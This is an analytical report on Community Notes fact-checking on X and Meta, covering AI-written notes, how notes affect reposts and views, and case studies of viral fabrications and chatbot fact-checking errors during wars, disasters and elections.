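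Miller and colleagues work on the product they are evaluating, so their interpretations need some care. The 60% figure concerns submission, not publication, and excludes posts with a note from only one writer. They also report that the program's notes received 55% of all views of published notes, and they attribute this to its speed. Those shares mean that its average published note got about 13% more views than the average published note by other writers. But the program also avoids posts with low visibility, which could produce the same difference even if its notes were no faster.

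The 86% increase is in the number of notes, and AI writers may not have caused all of it, because X also introduced the scorer that accepts fewer ratings during that year. Still, AI writers do not seem to have simply replaced people. If they were writing 50–60% of published notes by September, people were still publishing roughly 75–93% as many as before. In June, 42% of posts with a published note had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI notes and were satisfied, although some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer. Another 30% had no AI proposal, so a large part of the coverage still depended entirely on people.

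### Time to a verdict

R Street Institute compared how long AI and human notes took to receive a verdict between September 2025 and March 2026. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference of only 18 minutes that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.058). Such measures normally start when someone submits a note, so they exclude any time a program saves by submitting earlier. But they show that AI notes went through rating at about the same pace as human notes.

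Over the same period, X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. Counting ratings on unpublished notes too, AI writers received 304 ratings for each note published, and human writers received 908. AI writers therefore helped X publish more notes for the same number of volunteer ratings, but X did not publish their notes much faster.

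The field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* suggests that submitting a note early could increase its chances of publication. The researchers' program wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The program was often late because it had to wait for enough users to flag a post. Where both types of note existed, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note collected 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

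This disadvantage seems to come largely from timing. When AI and human notes appeared at about the same time, the researchers found no evidence that the AI notes attracted fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored higher than human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average adjusted rating of 0.56 to be published, while one with 51 ratings needs only 0.47. Drafting a note faster can therefore improve its chance of being published, because it has more time to collect ratings while people are still looking at the post.

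The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, partly because the program that wrote them had no reverse image search and could not read hidden watermarks. The program's most common distinctive fault was writing notes that people thought unnecessary. On average, 36.6% of the less favorable ratings of AI notes carried the complaint "note not needed", compared with 25.7% for human notes. The program had often taken a joke or an opinion literally.

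AI programs wrote 7.4% of all notes in the seven months R Street's study covered, while X's program alone wrote 41% of proposals in June. That program has access to the fastest feed and usually submits before other writers, so the median delay may have fallen since March. It also uses few ratings per published note, which leaves volunteers more time for other notes. But more drafts now compete for the same volunteers, and processing and the holding period still take about an hour.

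Miller and colleagues report how early their program submits notes but not how long those notes take to appear. In Laprevotte's replay, which runs through August, X still took more than 35.6 hours to publish the slowest tenth of the notes that both systems accepted. The evidence that AI writers have increased the number of published notes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have sped up publication.

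### Drafts that people and AI revise together

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let people improve an AI draft instead of writing their own. When an experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to produce a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 note versions that appeared on 10,600 posts up to early May.

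The suggestions helped, as final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts and notes with more revisions improved more. But X published only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. Collaborative notes also took longer to get a verdict.

The main problem was a lack of raters. Even counting everyone who had rated any version, the median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. With five ratings, Laprevotte's formula would require an average adjusted rating of 1.12, although the highest rating anyone can give is 1. Revision makes the shortage worse, because X treats each new version as a new note with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

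The low publication rate may also reflect the posts themselves. Of these posts, 76.5% had no other proposed note, perhaps because they were harder to check or attracted less attention. Collaborative notes may therefore extend coverage slightly, but they are a poor way to correct a post that is spreading quickly. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version to the next and notifying earlier raters when a note changes.

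### False posts that never get a note

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 20.5% of the X posts but only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about fraud in New York's mayoral election. AFP had already published the evidence a note writer would need for all these posts, so faster research alone would not have solved the problem.

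Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its old US fact-checking program, and that its notes program is still new. That increase is compatible with 3% coverage of AFP's sample, because contributors choose different posts from professional fact-checkers. They can also add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which the fact-checking program excluded. AFP's sample of false posts isn't random either. Still, a higher total does little to help people who read a false vaccine claim that has no note.

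Meta's program has grown quickly. In September 2025, Meta reported that about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published about 6% of them. A year later, it counted more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 posts, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, reports that Meta built its system on X's open-source algorithm but does not allow AI note writers. People can use AI to help write notes, but they must submit the notes themselves. The list of notes awaiting ratings favors recent notes and those on posts with many views, which should help with fast-moving fabrications. When Meta publishes a note, it also notifies people who have reposted the post, commented on it, or rated or requested a note for it.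 These notifications reach some of the people who saw the post before the note appeared, but not those who scrolled on without interacting.

The Board had "serious doubts" about how far notes could address misinformation linked to harm, because notes come late, few are published, and they depend on reliable sources elsewhere. It cited a study which found that users never saw the note on 74% of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate one. It also cited two estimates of the average delay before a note is published on X, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. Averages like these are sensitive to a few very late notes.

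Meta gave the Board some performance data in confidence, but not enough for it to analyze how well the American program worked. The Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, partly because delays are especially harmful there. Meta told the Board that it had no provisions for adapting or suspending the feature in a crisis.

Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June, that it would implement the Board's recommendation "in part" and keep the Board informed about its criteria for expansion. In September, it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. Meta hopes notes will eventually replace professional fact-checking there, but during the test the public can't see them and fact-checking continues.

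### The case for waiting

A low publication rate is not necessarily a fault. The Oversight Board acknowledges that it may result from thresholds deliberately set high to put quality and perceived legitimacy ahead of volume. Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. A study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% were entirely accurate. However, there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and the figure may not apply to a war-zone video that nobody has yet identified.

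Slow consensus also gives human raters a chance to stop false alarms and needless corrections before the public sees them. Their independence matters more now that so few people control the programs. Indicator warned that influence over notes was shifting to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X's Keith Coleman replied that people clearly value AI notes. The ratings support his claim, but they are evidence only because the people who run the programs don't decide what gets published.

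The argument from trust is weaker. Research cited by Laprevotte found that people trusted notes more than bare misinformation warnings, largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. A note published after 20 minutes could contain the same explanation. Faster publication would reduce this trust mainly if it led to more errors, or if readers cared that people with different views had agreed on the note.

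The risk of manipulation is a stronger reason for caution, but the present system protects well against only one kind. Laprevotte simulated attacks by coordinated accounts with an established rating history, using 10,000 undecided notes and 10,000 published ones. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded against his copy of X's main scorer, and how often they would succeed if X also published notes that passed his quicker rule.

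| Attackers' aim | Accounts | Main scorer only | With the quicker rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an undecided note published | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| | 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| Get a published note taken down | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| | 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A few accounts can rarely get a note published through the main scorer, but a single account could take down nearly a quarter of published notes, probably because so many notes barely pass. In one copy of the scorer, the median published note had a helpfulness score of 0.416, against a threshold of 0.40. The high threshold usually prevents a small group from attaching a false note to a true post, but it also makes it easy for supporters of a fabrication to remove an accurate note.

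The quicker rule makes accurate notes harder to remove, but attackers with five accounts would succeed in publishing a note more than four times as often as under the main scorer alone. Laprevotte also tested a safeguard that requires a note to still qualify after losing one strong supporting rating. It reduced the five-account success rate from 17.7% to 11.9% of attempts, still about three times the rate for the main scorer alone. It also cut the rule's median lead over X from about 54 minutes to about ten.

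## Measurements on X: what a published note does to views and reposts

X's public records show roughly when a note became visible but don't include the post's views or reposts. Researchers have had to collect those counts themselves and then estimate what they would have been without the note.

### Building a comparison for each post

Slaughter and colleagues collected the most detailed data. Between March 16 and June 23, 2023, they monitored the web page that lists newly proposed notes. As soon as a note appeared there, they began recording the post's views, reposts, likes and replies every five minutes, and continued for three weeks. Of the 40,078 posts they followed, 6,757 received a published note and the other 33,321 had only unpublished notes.

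Widely shared posts are more likely to get a published note, so comparing the averages of posts with and without one would be misleading. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset in which posts with a published note had a median of 432 reposts after 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts without one. Taken at face value, those figures would suggest that notes help posts spread.

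Slaughter and colleagues instead used the synthetic control method, which blends several posts without a visible note into a comparison for each post that has one. The blend is a weighted average:

expected count at time t = w₁ × (count of post 1 at time t) + w₂ × (count of post 2 at time t) + …

Software chooses the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) so that the blend matches the noted post as closely as possible until the note appears. After that, the blend is an estimate of how the post would have continued without the note.

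Suppose a post has 10,000 reposts when its note appears. At the same age, two similar posts had 8,000 and 12,000 reposts, which also average 10,000. Two days later, those two posts have 10,000 and 16,000 reposts, an average of 13,000. If the noted post has only 11,500 by then, the note prevented an estimated 1,500 reposts. That is half of the 3,000 reposts expected after the note appeared, but only 11.5% of the expected total of 13,000.

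The researchers drew each blend from the 1,000 most similar posts. The blend had to match the original post's views, replies, likes and reposts simultaneously over up to 12 hours of history, as well as its author's follower count and the shape of its repost chain. The researchers adjusted for any remaining mismatch and compared each post with its blend for 48 hours after the note appeared.

The method would overstate the effect of notes if noted posts were about to slow down anyway. To check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and they found no effect during that hour. Their conclusions also held when they limited the blended comparison to posts whose unpublished notes had scored well, and when they matched posts by content. Outside events are harder to rule out. Notes rely on published sources, so a news report that gives raters the evidence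 to approve a note may also persuade people to stop sharing the post.

### Fewer reposts, nearly as many views

The table shows the average results 48 hours after a note appeared. (The journal issued a correction in 2026, and the version of the paper from March that year gives the same figures.)

| | Expected without a note | Prevented by the note | Cut in further growth | Cut in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
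| Reposts | 2,234 | 259 | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 2,134 | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 158 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 160,000 | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Judging roughly from these percentages, people who saw a noted post were much less willing to endorse it but discussed it almost as much as before. After the note, posts gained 86.5% of the views they would otherwise have gained but only 53.9% of the reposts, so reposts per view fell by about 38%. Likes per view fell by about 35%, and replies per view by about 10%.

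The drop in likes and reposts per view is slightly larger than the 25–34% that X found in its own randomized test during the American pilot of Community Notes. The two can be compared because both measure what people do when they see a post, while the 46.1% figure also includes reposts that never happened because fewer people saw the post. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, advise caution about X's result because X has not released the data. But because X's test used random assignment, it is the only one of these measurements that doesn't depend on finding comparable posts, and an outside team's results are now close to it.

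Slaughter and colleagues caution that some people may have kept their opinion of the post but become reluctant to show it. They also cite an internal analysis by X in which people who saw a note were less likely to agree with a misleading post.

Views may have fallen so much less than reposts partly because notes have least effect on an author's regular audience. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes shortened repost chains by more than the drop in the number of reposts would explain, as one would expect if notes mainly deter people who come across a post through someone else. In Chuai and colleagues' sample of about 3,100 posts, notes cut reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among those who had. The effect was also weaker for posts from verified accounts and accounts with many followers, which can reach a large audience without reposts.

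The view counts combine views from every source, including the algorithmic and chronological feeds, so they can't show whether X's algorithm also changed how often it recommended a post. The loss of 160,000 views could mean that the algorithm recommended the post as often as before and that all the missing views would have come through reposts. It could also mean that the drop in likes and reposts led the algorithm to show the post 250,000 fewer times, while people curious about the note added 90,000 views. Researchers would need separate view counts for each source to tell which happened.

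### Early notes and late notes

The best field evidence that speed matters is the difference between early and late notes. The fastest quarter of notes, which took 1 to 12 hours to appear, cut total reposts by 24.9%, while the slowest quarter, which took more than 47 hours, cut them by only 0.1%. From the fastest quarter to the slowest, notes prevented an average of 673, 285, 95 and 2 reposts per post. The fastest quarter therefore accounted for nearly two thirds of the reposts prevented, and the faster half for about nine tenths.

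At most part of the difference is due to fast notes appearing on bigger posts. Dividing the prevented reposts by the percentage cuts shows that posts in the first three groups would have averaged about 2,700, 2,300 and 2,200 reposts without a note.

But nobody assigned the notes' speed at random. Notes about altered media were among those with the largest effects, and an obviously altered picture may be quick to correct and embarrassing to share. Posts with a single image lost 50.7% of their further reposts, while text-only posts lost 37.9%. Chuai and colleagues, however, report a smaller effect on posts with media in one part of their paper and a larger one in another. If easily debunked posts make up most of the fastest group, the 24.9% overstates what faster notes would achieve on harder cases.

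The method also needs at least an hour of a post's history to build the comparison, so Slaughter and colleagues left out posts that received a note within their first hour. For views and likes, they had data only from the moment someone proposed a note, so they also left out posts whose note was published less than an hour after it was proposed.

A note published ten minutes after a post could prevent more of its spread, but it might have less effect on each reader at first. The first people to see a post are often the author's followers, and notes seem to have less effect on people who already interact with the author.

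The quarter of posts whose notes took longest to appear gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies after the note than their comparisons did, but 22.2% fewer likes and 6.2% fewer reposts. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that a note can draw people back to a post most users had forgotten. The renewed attention could also come before the note, since an old post that starts circulating again will attract raters as well as readers, and their ratings may finally get the note published.

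Either way, most of the extra views were not endorsements. They also came late, when posts had little growth left, so even a fairly large percentage increase added few views.

Faster notes had larger effects on views and the other measures, as they did on reposts, so an early note probably cuts further views by more than the average of 13.5%. The earlier estimate that notes without any delay would reduce total views by 13.5% may therefore be somewhat too low.

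The wording of a note also seems to matter, and an AI writer can control it without losing speed. Notes that a fifth-grader could read cut further reposts by 47.4%, compared with 38.8% for those above tenth-grade level. Notes of two or three sentences did slightly better than shorter or longer ones. Notes also cut further reposts more on right-leaning posts (55.1%) than on left-leaning ones (41.8%), although earlier studies had found Republicans less likely than Democrats to rate notes as helpful.

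### Why other studies give different numbers

Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément compared 575 tweets whose notes scored just above 0.40, the cutoff X uses to publish notes, with 711 whose notes scored just below it. Notes on either side of the cutoff are probably of similar quality, so a sudden difference in retweets there is likely to come from publishing the note. Published notes cut further retweets by 49.1%, replies by 32.4% and quote tweets by 34.6%.

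A second analysis paired 1,700 noted tweets with tweets that had spread almost identically until the note appeared. The noted tweets then gained an average of 594 retweets instead of an expected 1,250, a reduction of 52.4%. Over a tweet's whole life, notes reduced retweets by 16% in one analysis and 21% in the other.

Chuai and colleagues used a much larger sample and a method called difference-in-differences. They matched each noted post with a similar post that had no visible note and compared how much each one slowed down. Suppose both posts are gaining 30 reposts every 15 minutes, and some hours later the post without a note is gaining 15 and the noted post 6. The noted post would also have been expected to gain 15, so it is spreading 60% more slowly than expected. Across 40,900 posts, the average reduction was 61.2%.

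The 61.2% estimate is higher than Slaughter and colleagues' 46.1% because Chuai and colleagues' data run from October 2022 to June 2024, and notes became more effective over that time. In the earlier version of their study, the cut rose from 24.5% in the first month to 70.5% in the last. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, their monthly estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%. Chuai and colleagues also recorded only the first 36 hours of each post and needed 12 hours of data after the note, so their main estimate appears to leave out notes that took more than a day.

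Their figure for the lifetime effect, 14.9%, is an average that weights every post equally. Posts averaged 1,792 actual reposts against 2,222 expected, which implies a reduction of about 19% in total reposts. The 19% is the better figure to compare with Slaughter and colleagues' 11.6%, which is also a reduction in total reposts.

One study seems to contradict all of these. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) examined tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. X made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and worldwide that December, and the study found no evidence that either step reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets.

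This study counted each post's total engagement, most of which came before any note. It also covered the first months of the program, when notes worked least well. If a quarter of a post's reposts were still to come when a note appeared, and the note cut those by 24.5%, the total would fall by only about 6%. Reposts vary so much between posts that a difference this small is easy to miss.

The roll-out study also had to compare different tweets from before and after the worldwide launch, and the kinds of tweets that contributors fact-checked had changed too. Engagement with fact-checked tweets fell after the launch, but it fell for accurate tweets as well. The decline disappeared when the researchers looked only at authors whose tweets contributors had fact-checked both before and after the launch.

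| Study | Period | Comparison | Cut in further reposts | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's own test | Pilot phase | People randomly shown notes or not | 25–34% per person (likes and reposts) | – |
| Chuai and colleagues (roll-out) | July 2021–April 2023 | Tweets before and after notes became public | – | None detected |
| Renault and colleagues | December 2022–December 2023 | Notes just above and below the cutoff; matched pairs | 49.1% and 52.4% | 16% and 21% |
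| Slaughter and colleagues | March–June 2023 | Blend of similar posts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues (individual posts) | October 2022–June 2024 | Matched posts | 61.2% | 14.9% |

The studies are less independent than they appear in the table. All three researchers on the cutoff study, and three of the four on the roll-out study, later worked on Chuai and colleagues' study of individual posts. Slaughter and colleagues are a separate team and used a different method, which makes the close match for spring 2023 more persuasive. Still, all the outside studies compare posts that received a published note with posts that didn't, and they could share an error if raters tend to agree on a note just as a post's spread is slowing.

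### Deleted posts and withdrawn notes

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion jumped by 94.3% at the cutoff for publishing a note. In the earlier version of their study, authors had deleted 9.8% of posts without a visible note and 17.3% of posts with one. Renault and colleagues found that authors deleted 8.6% of tweets with notes just below the cutoff and 15.8% of tweets with notes just above it. Account suspensions did not jump at the cutoff, so X does not seem to have been punishing the authors.

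Another study, in *Information Systems Research*, found a smaller effect. According to the University of Rochester, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if the note stayed hidden, and verified users were especially quick to delete. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) reports that these deletions often happen quickly and attributes them to reputational pressure.

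X's data don't show when an author deleted a post, so researchers can't tell how many views deletion prevented. For a generous estimate, suppose notes lead authors to delete an additional 7.5% of posts immediately, and the view figures exclude this effect entirely. The reduction in views after the note would then rise from 13.5% to about 20%, and the reduction in total views from 5.5% to about 8%. That would be a substantial improvement, but most of the views would still have come before the note.

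Being corrected does not seem to make users more careful afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users who had received a visible note with users who had written similar posts but whose notes stayed hidden. A user who regularly posts fabrications therefore needs a new correction each time.

Published notes can disappear if later ratings are unfavorable. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes, 13,202 in all, later disappeared. Notes on political and health posts and on posts by verified users were more likely to disappear, while those on posts with media were less likely to. Chuai and colleagues counted a post as noted from the moment its first note appeared. If some of those notes disappeared within hours, a note that stayed up would probably have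 a larger effect than their average suggests.

### Since AI writers arrived

All of these measurements date from before X admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of how notes have affected views or reposts since then. Miller and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report how many notes X's own program produces and how often people see them, but they cite the older studies for the effect on sharing. Cost may be one obstacle to new research, since Renault and colleagues paid $5,000 a month for access to minute-by-minute data.

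The 2023 results allow a rough estimate of how much AI notes reduce reposts. X's feeds supply posts to AI writers at a median age of about 3 to 10 hours, and by R Street Institute's count, AI notes then take a median of 6 hours to get a verdict. A typical AI note might therefore appear 9 to 16 hours after the post, or slightly later with X's holding period included. The median note in spring 2023 took about 23 hours. If readers still respond as they did then, a typical AI note would cut total reposts by between 12% and 25%, the reductions for the two fastest groups of notes in 2023. The average reduction for all notes that year was 11.6%.

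Readers may not respond in the same way, however. X labels AI-written notes as AI-generated on a note's details page, and some people may trust them less. Notes are also more common than in 2023, so each one may be less embarrassing for the author and less surprising to readers. But X now automatically adds an existing note to other posts with the same image or link. For a fabrication that spreads as many copies, this could matter more than the speed of the first note, because later copies can carry a correction from the start.

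## Case reports: fabrications during wars, disasters and elections

Measurements of how notes affect spread cover only posts that received one. Case reports also cover fabrications that never did.

### The destroyed airport

On May 27, 2025, an Instagram creator of AI content posted a video of a wrecked airport terminal. Israel and Iran began exchanging strikes in mid-June, and an X user presented the clip as Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack. His caption said the video was not AI and that people could "confirm with Grok". The Indian fact-checking site NewsMeter traced the clip to Instagram and published a correct verdict on June 15.

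The uploader himself also asked Grok about the video, and Grok called it "likely fabricated". DFRLab found that users still tagged the chatbot another 353 times and that it replied 312 times. In 31% of its replies before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and in another 3% it accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as appearing in the video, but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

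A note was visible by 2:39 pm Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note to reject the video 67 times, though a few replies still called the footage real. The post passed 6.8 million views, or about 22,000 for each of Grok's replies. The check failed because roughly a third of the early answers were wrong and most viewers probably never opened the thread containing the correct ones. The note on X also didn't reach people who saw the story on other platforms. On June 16, according to SeeCheck's *Ben Gurion Airport Was Not Destroyed In an Iranian Attack*, Facebook and Instagram accounts were posting frames from an AI-made video of the airport in ruins.

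Accurate news made some of the fakes harder to catch. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited real reports from CNN and CBS News and concluded that the footage looked authentic. Those reports established that Iran was attacking Israel, but they were not about the video. Chopra (2025) reports in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* that Grok and Perplexity also confirmed a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

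Grok handled another rumor from the same week better. An X user repeated a claim he had earlier posted as an April Fools' joke, that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. The post still got over four million views, although nobody knows how many it would have had without those replies.

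### Real photographs, wrong dates

On June 9, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photos of National Guard troops sleeping on the floor in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them during protests. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had published the photos that day. One of the earliest replies included a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that said the photos showed Kabul airport in August 2021 and named a US military image archive as the source. Tuquero (2025) searched that archive and found no match (*How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*).

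PolitiFact published Tuquero's check on June 10, and the user who had posted the screenshot accepted that the photos were not from Afghanistan. By then the accusation had spread. Nicole Dirks of NewsGuard found that one post with a ChatGPT answer had 214,300 views within two days. A post by the activist Laura Loomer, who said that Newsom had used an AI photo, had 341,000 views.

The check here was wrong, and its speed made the error worse because it arrived before the professional check. Grok gave a similar answer. When a user pointed it to the *Chronicle*, Grok replied that the photos were still likely from 2021, "probably the U.S. Capitol", according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*.

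During the same protests, Grok correctly traced a photo of bricks to a Malaysian building supplier, and it recognized riot footage from 2020 that Senator Ted Cruz had shared as new. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, reproduces both answers. Grok could cite Community Notes and published fact-checks about the bricks, but a genuine new photo has no such history. Reverse image searches found no copies of Newsom's pictures from before June 9, as one would expect if they were new, but the chatbots still attributed them to an older source.

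The same kind of error recurred in the next war with Iran, after a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Grok wrongly attributed footage of the aftermath to a 2014 school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and photos of freshly dug graves to Jakarta, according to Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*. People also asked Grok more questions that day, when reliable information was scarcest. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok, against a daily average of 1.27 million.

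Human raters can keep a mistake like this from appearing under a post, but they can't always stop it from spreading. In October 2025, a proposed Community Note wrongly said that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never published the note, but CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread and that Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

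### The invented hero of Bondi Beach

A chatbot can also get a story wrong after the evidence is available. On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, disarmed one of them, but a fake news site registered that day credited a fictional IT worker named Edward Crabtree. The times below come from Indicator and Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025).

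| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:45 pm | Al-Ahmed disarms a gunman |
| About 7:45 pm | Footage of him circulates on X |
| By 9:46 pm | The Crabtree article is on X |
| By about 11 pm | The television network 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake |
| 12:20 am | The analyst Nathan Ruser documents the hoax on X |
| 12:25 am | Grok first names Crabtree as the hero |
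| Next few hours | Grok wavers, then calls the story AI-generated fake news |
| 4 am | Grok is still repeating the hoax to some users |

The correct information was public about 75 minutes after the article's first known appearance on X, and well before Grok's first wrong answer. A chatbot that answers each question separately can also repeat an error it has already corrected for someone else. Users often asked Grok about Crabtree to use the answer against posts praising al-Ahmed.

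Many notes were also drafted. Indicator found 358 proposed Community Notes on the subject over three days, and on the day of the attack they made up more than 11% of all the notes people and programs wrote on X. It is less clear how much harm Grok's false answers did. Startup Daily's article expresses doubt that they spread widely but gives no view counts.

### Two hurricanes

After Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the United States in the fall of 2024, false claims about the relief effort spread widely. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up a web page to rebut them. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the research group ISD, collected 50 false or harmful posts about the storms with high engagement on X. Together, the posts had more than 111 million views.

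Only five of the 50 posts ever showed a Community Note. The typical delay for those five was 46 hours, which ISD calls an average in one place and a median in another. In the 2023 measurements, notes that took between 23 and 47 hours cut total reposts by only about 4%. Faster notes would have helped only those five posts, so the main failure was that the other 45 never showed one.

Half of those 45 posts had at least one proposed note that never gained enough support. If raters had approved a note for each of them, coverage would have risen from 10% to about 55%. The remaining posts had no proposed notes. AI note writers, which X did not allow until the following year, might have filled that gap.

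The gap was wider after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. ISD sampled 50 popular posts with false claims about who the gunman was. Just over 20% received a visible note, and almost 15% of the others had a proposed one, so about two thirds of the sample had neither. This is good evidence for automation, since a program that searched for such posts could at least have given raters draft notes to consider.

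Even a published note could disappear. After one appeared under a post that called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured" weather event, the post's author urged more than 100,000 followers to vote it down. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. ISD considers the appeal the likely cause.

### The Los Angeles vote count

In June 2026, a false claim about the Los Angeles mayoral primary prompted many drafts, but X published none of them. On the night of June 3, the Associated Press's automated feed collected new votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. Exactly one minute later, it collected the votes for a second group, including the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Posts on X then claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes, and one of them got 4.6 million views. An AP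 spokesperson told PolitiFact that Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass or the other leading candidate.

The screenshot was genuine, but the claim of fraud was false and easy to check against county records. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed those records and rejected the claim. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined the Community Notes records as of June 10 and found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, and AI programs had written some of them.

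Most of the notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed, so more time or more volunteers might not have helped. DiResta argues that when one political side has a strong motive to believe a claim, its raters can in effect veto an accurate correction. ISD's review of the 2024 US elections found a similar problem. Of the 25 proposed notes with the most votes, its analysts considered 11 accurate and necessary, but X had published only two.

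The rule also kept bad notes off the posts. Eight of the 60 notes defended the false claim. X's collaborative notes tool at first produced a misleading draft for the original viral post. It had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites had displayed but had not checked whether the vote count was right. Later versions were accurate, but if X had published machine-written drafts immediately, its first official comment on that post would have supported the rumor.

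Some of the pressure on people spreading the fraud claims came from outside X. Prediction markets, where people bet on election results, had paid influencers to post about the race. LAist's *On X, influencers are using prediction markets to sow distrust* reports that some fraud claims appeared in sponsored posts. Kalshi, one of these companies, eventually asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the election.

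### The Talarico recording

In October 2026, a fast correction came closest to stopping a fabrication from spreading. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, made no public appearances from September 30 to October 9. His campaign said he had the flu. On October 11, the influencer Nick Sortor posted a 47-second phone recording on X in which a woman at an Ohio mental health facility, the Lindner Center of Hope, appeared to say that Talarico had just been discharged.

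The center said the same day that it had never treated him, and Talarico said he had never been to Ohio. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) links to both statements and to Sortor's post. The center's denial came about 6.7 hours after the recording, according to the posting times encoded in X's post IDs. Lead Stories published its check that day, and the AP followed on October 12.

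The title of Saul (2026), *The Viral Talarico Rumor That Fell Apart in Hours*, is a fair description of the evidence. The facility at the center of the story had publicly contradicted the rumor before most newspapers covered it. The denial probably limited how far the claim could go as a serious news story.

A post making the claim already had millions of views when the center responded, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Republicans Promoted a False Rumor About Talarico* (2026). Many accounts were also repeating the story. An analysis described in IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) counted 605 copied or nearly identical posts, though it found no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. Nobody has published view counts from after the denial, so its effect on reach is unknown.

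No program could have written the decisive correction at noon, because the fact it depended on was not yet public. A careful AI checker could have reported that the campaign denied the story and that the recording was unconfirmed, which would have been useful but much weaker than a statement from the facility.

### Waiting for someone who knows

DiResta ran into this problem when she built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she separates claims about election rules from rumors about events. A program can check a polling place's closing time on an official website. But when a video seems to show a worker mishandling ballots, someone who knows what happened has to investigate and explain it. On election day, the officials who could do that are busy running the election.

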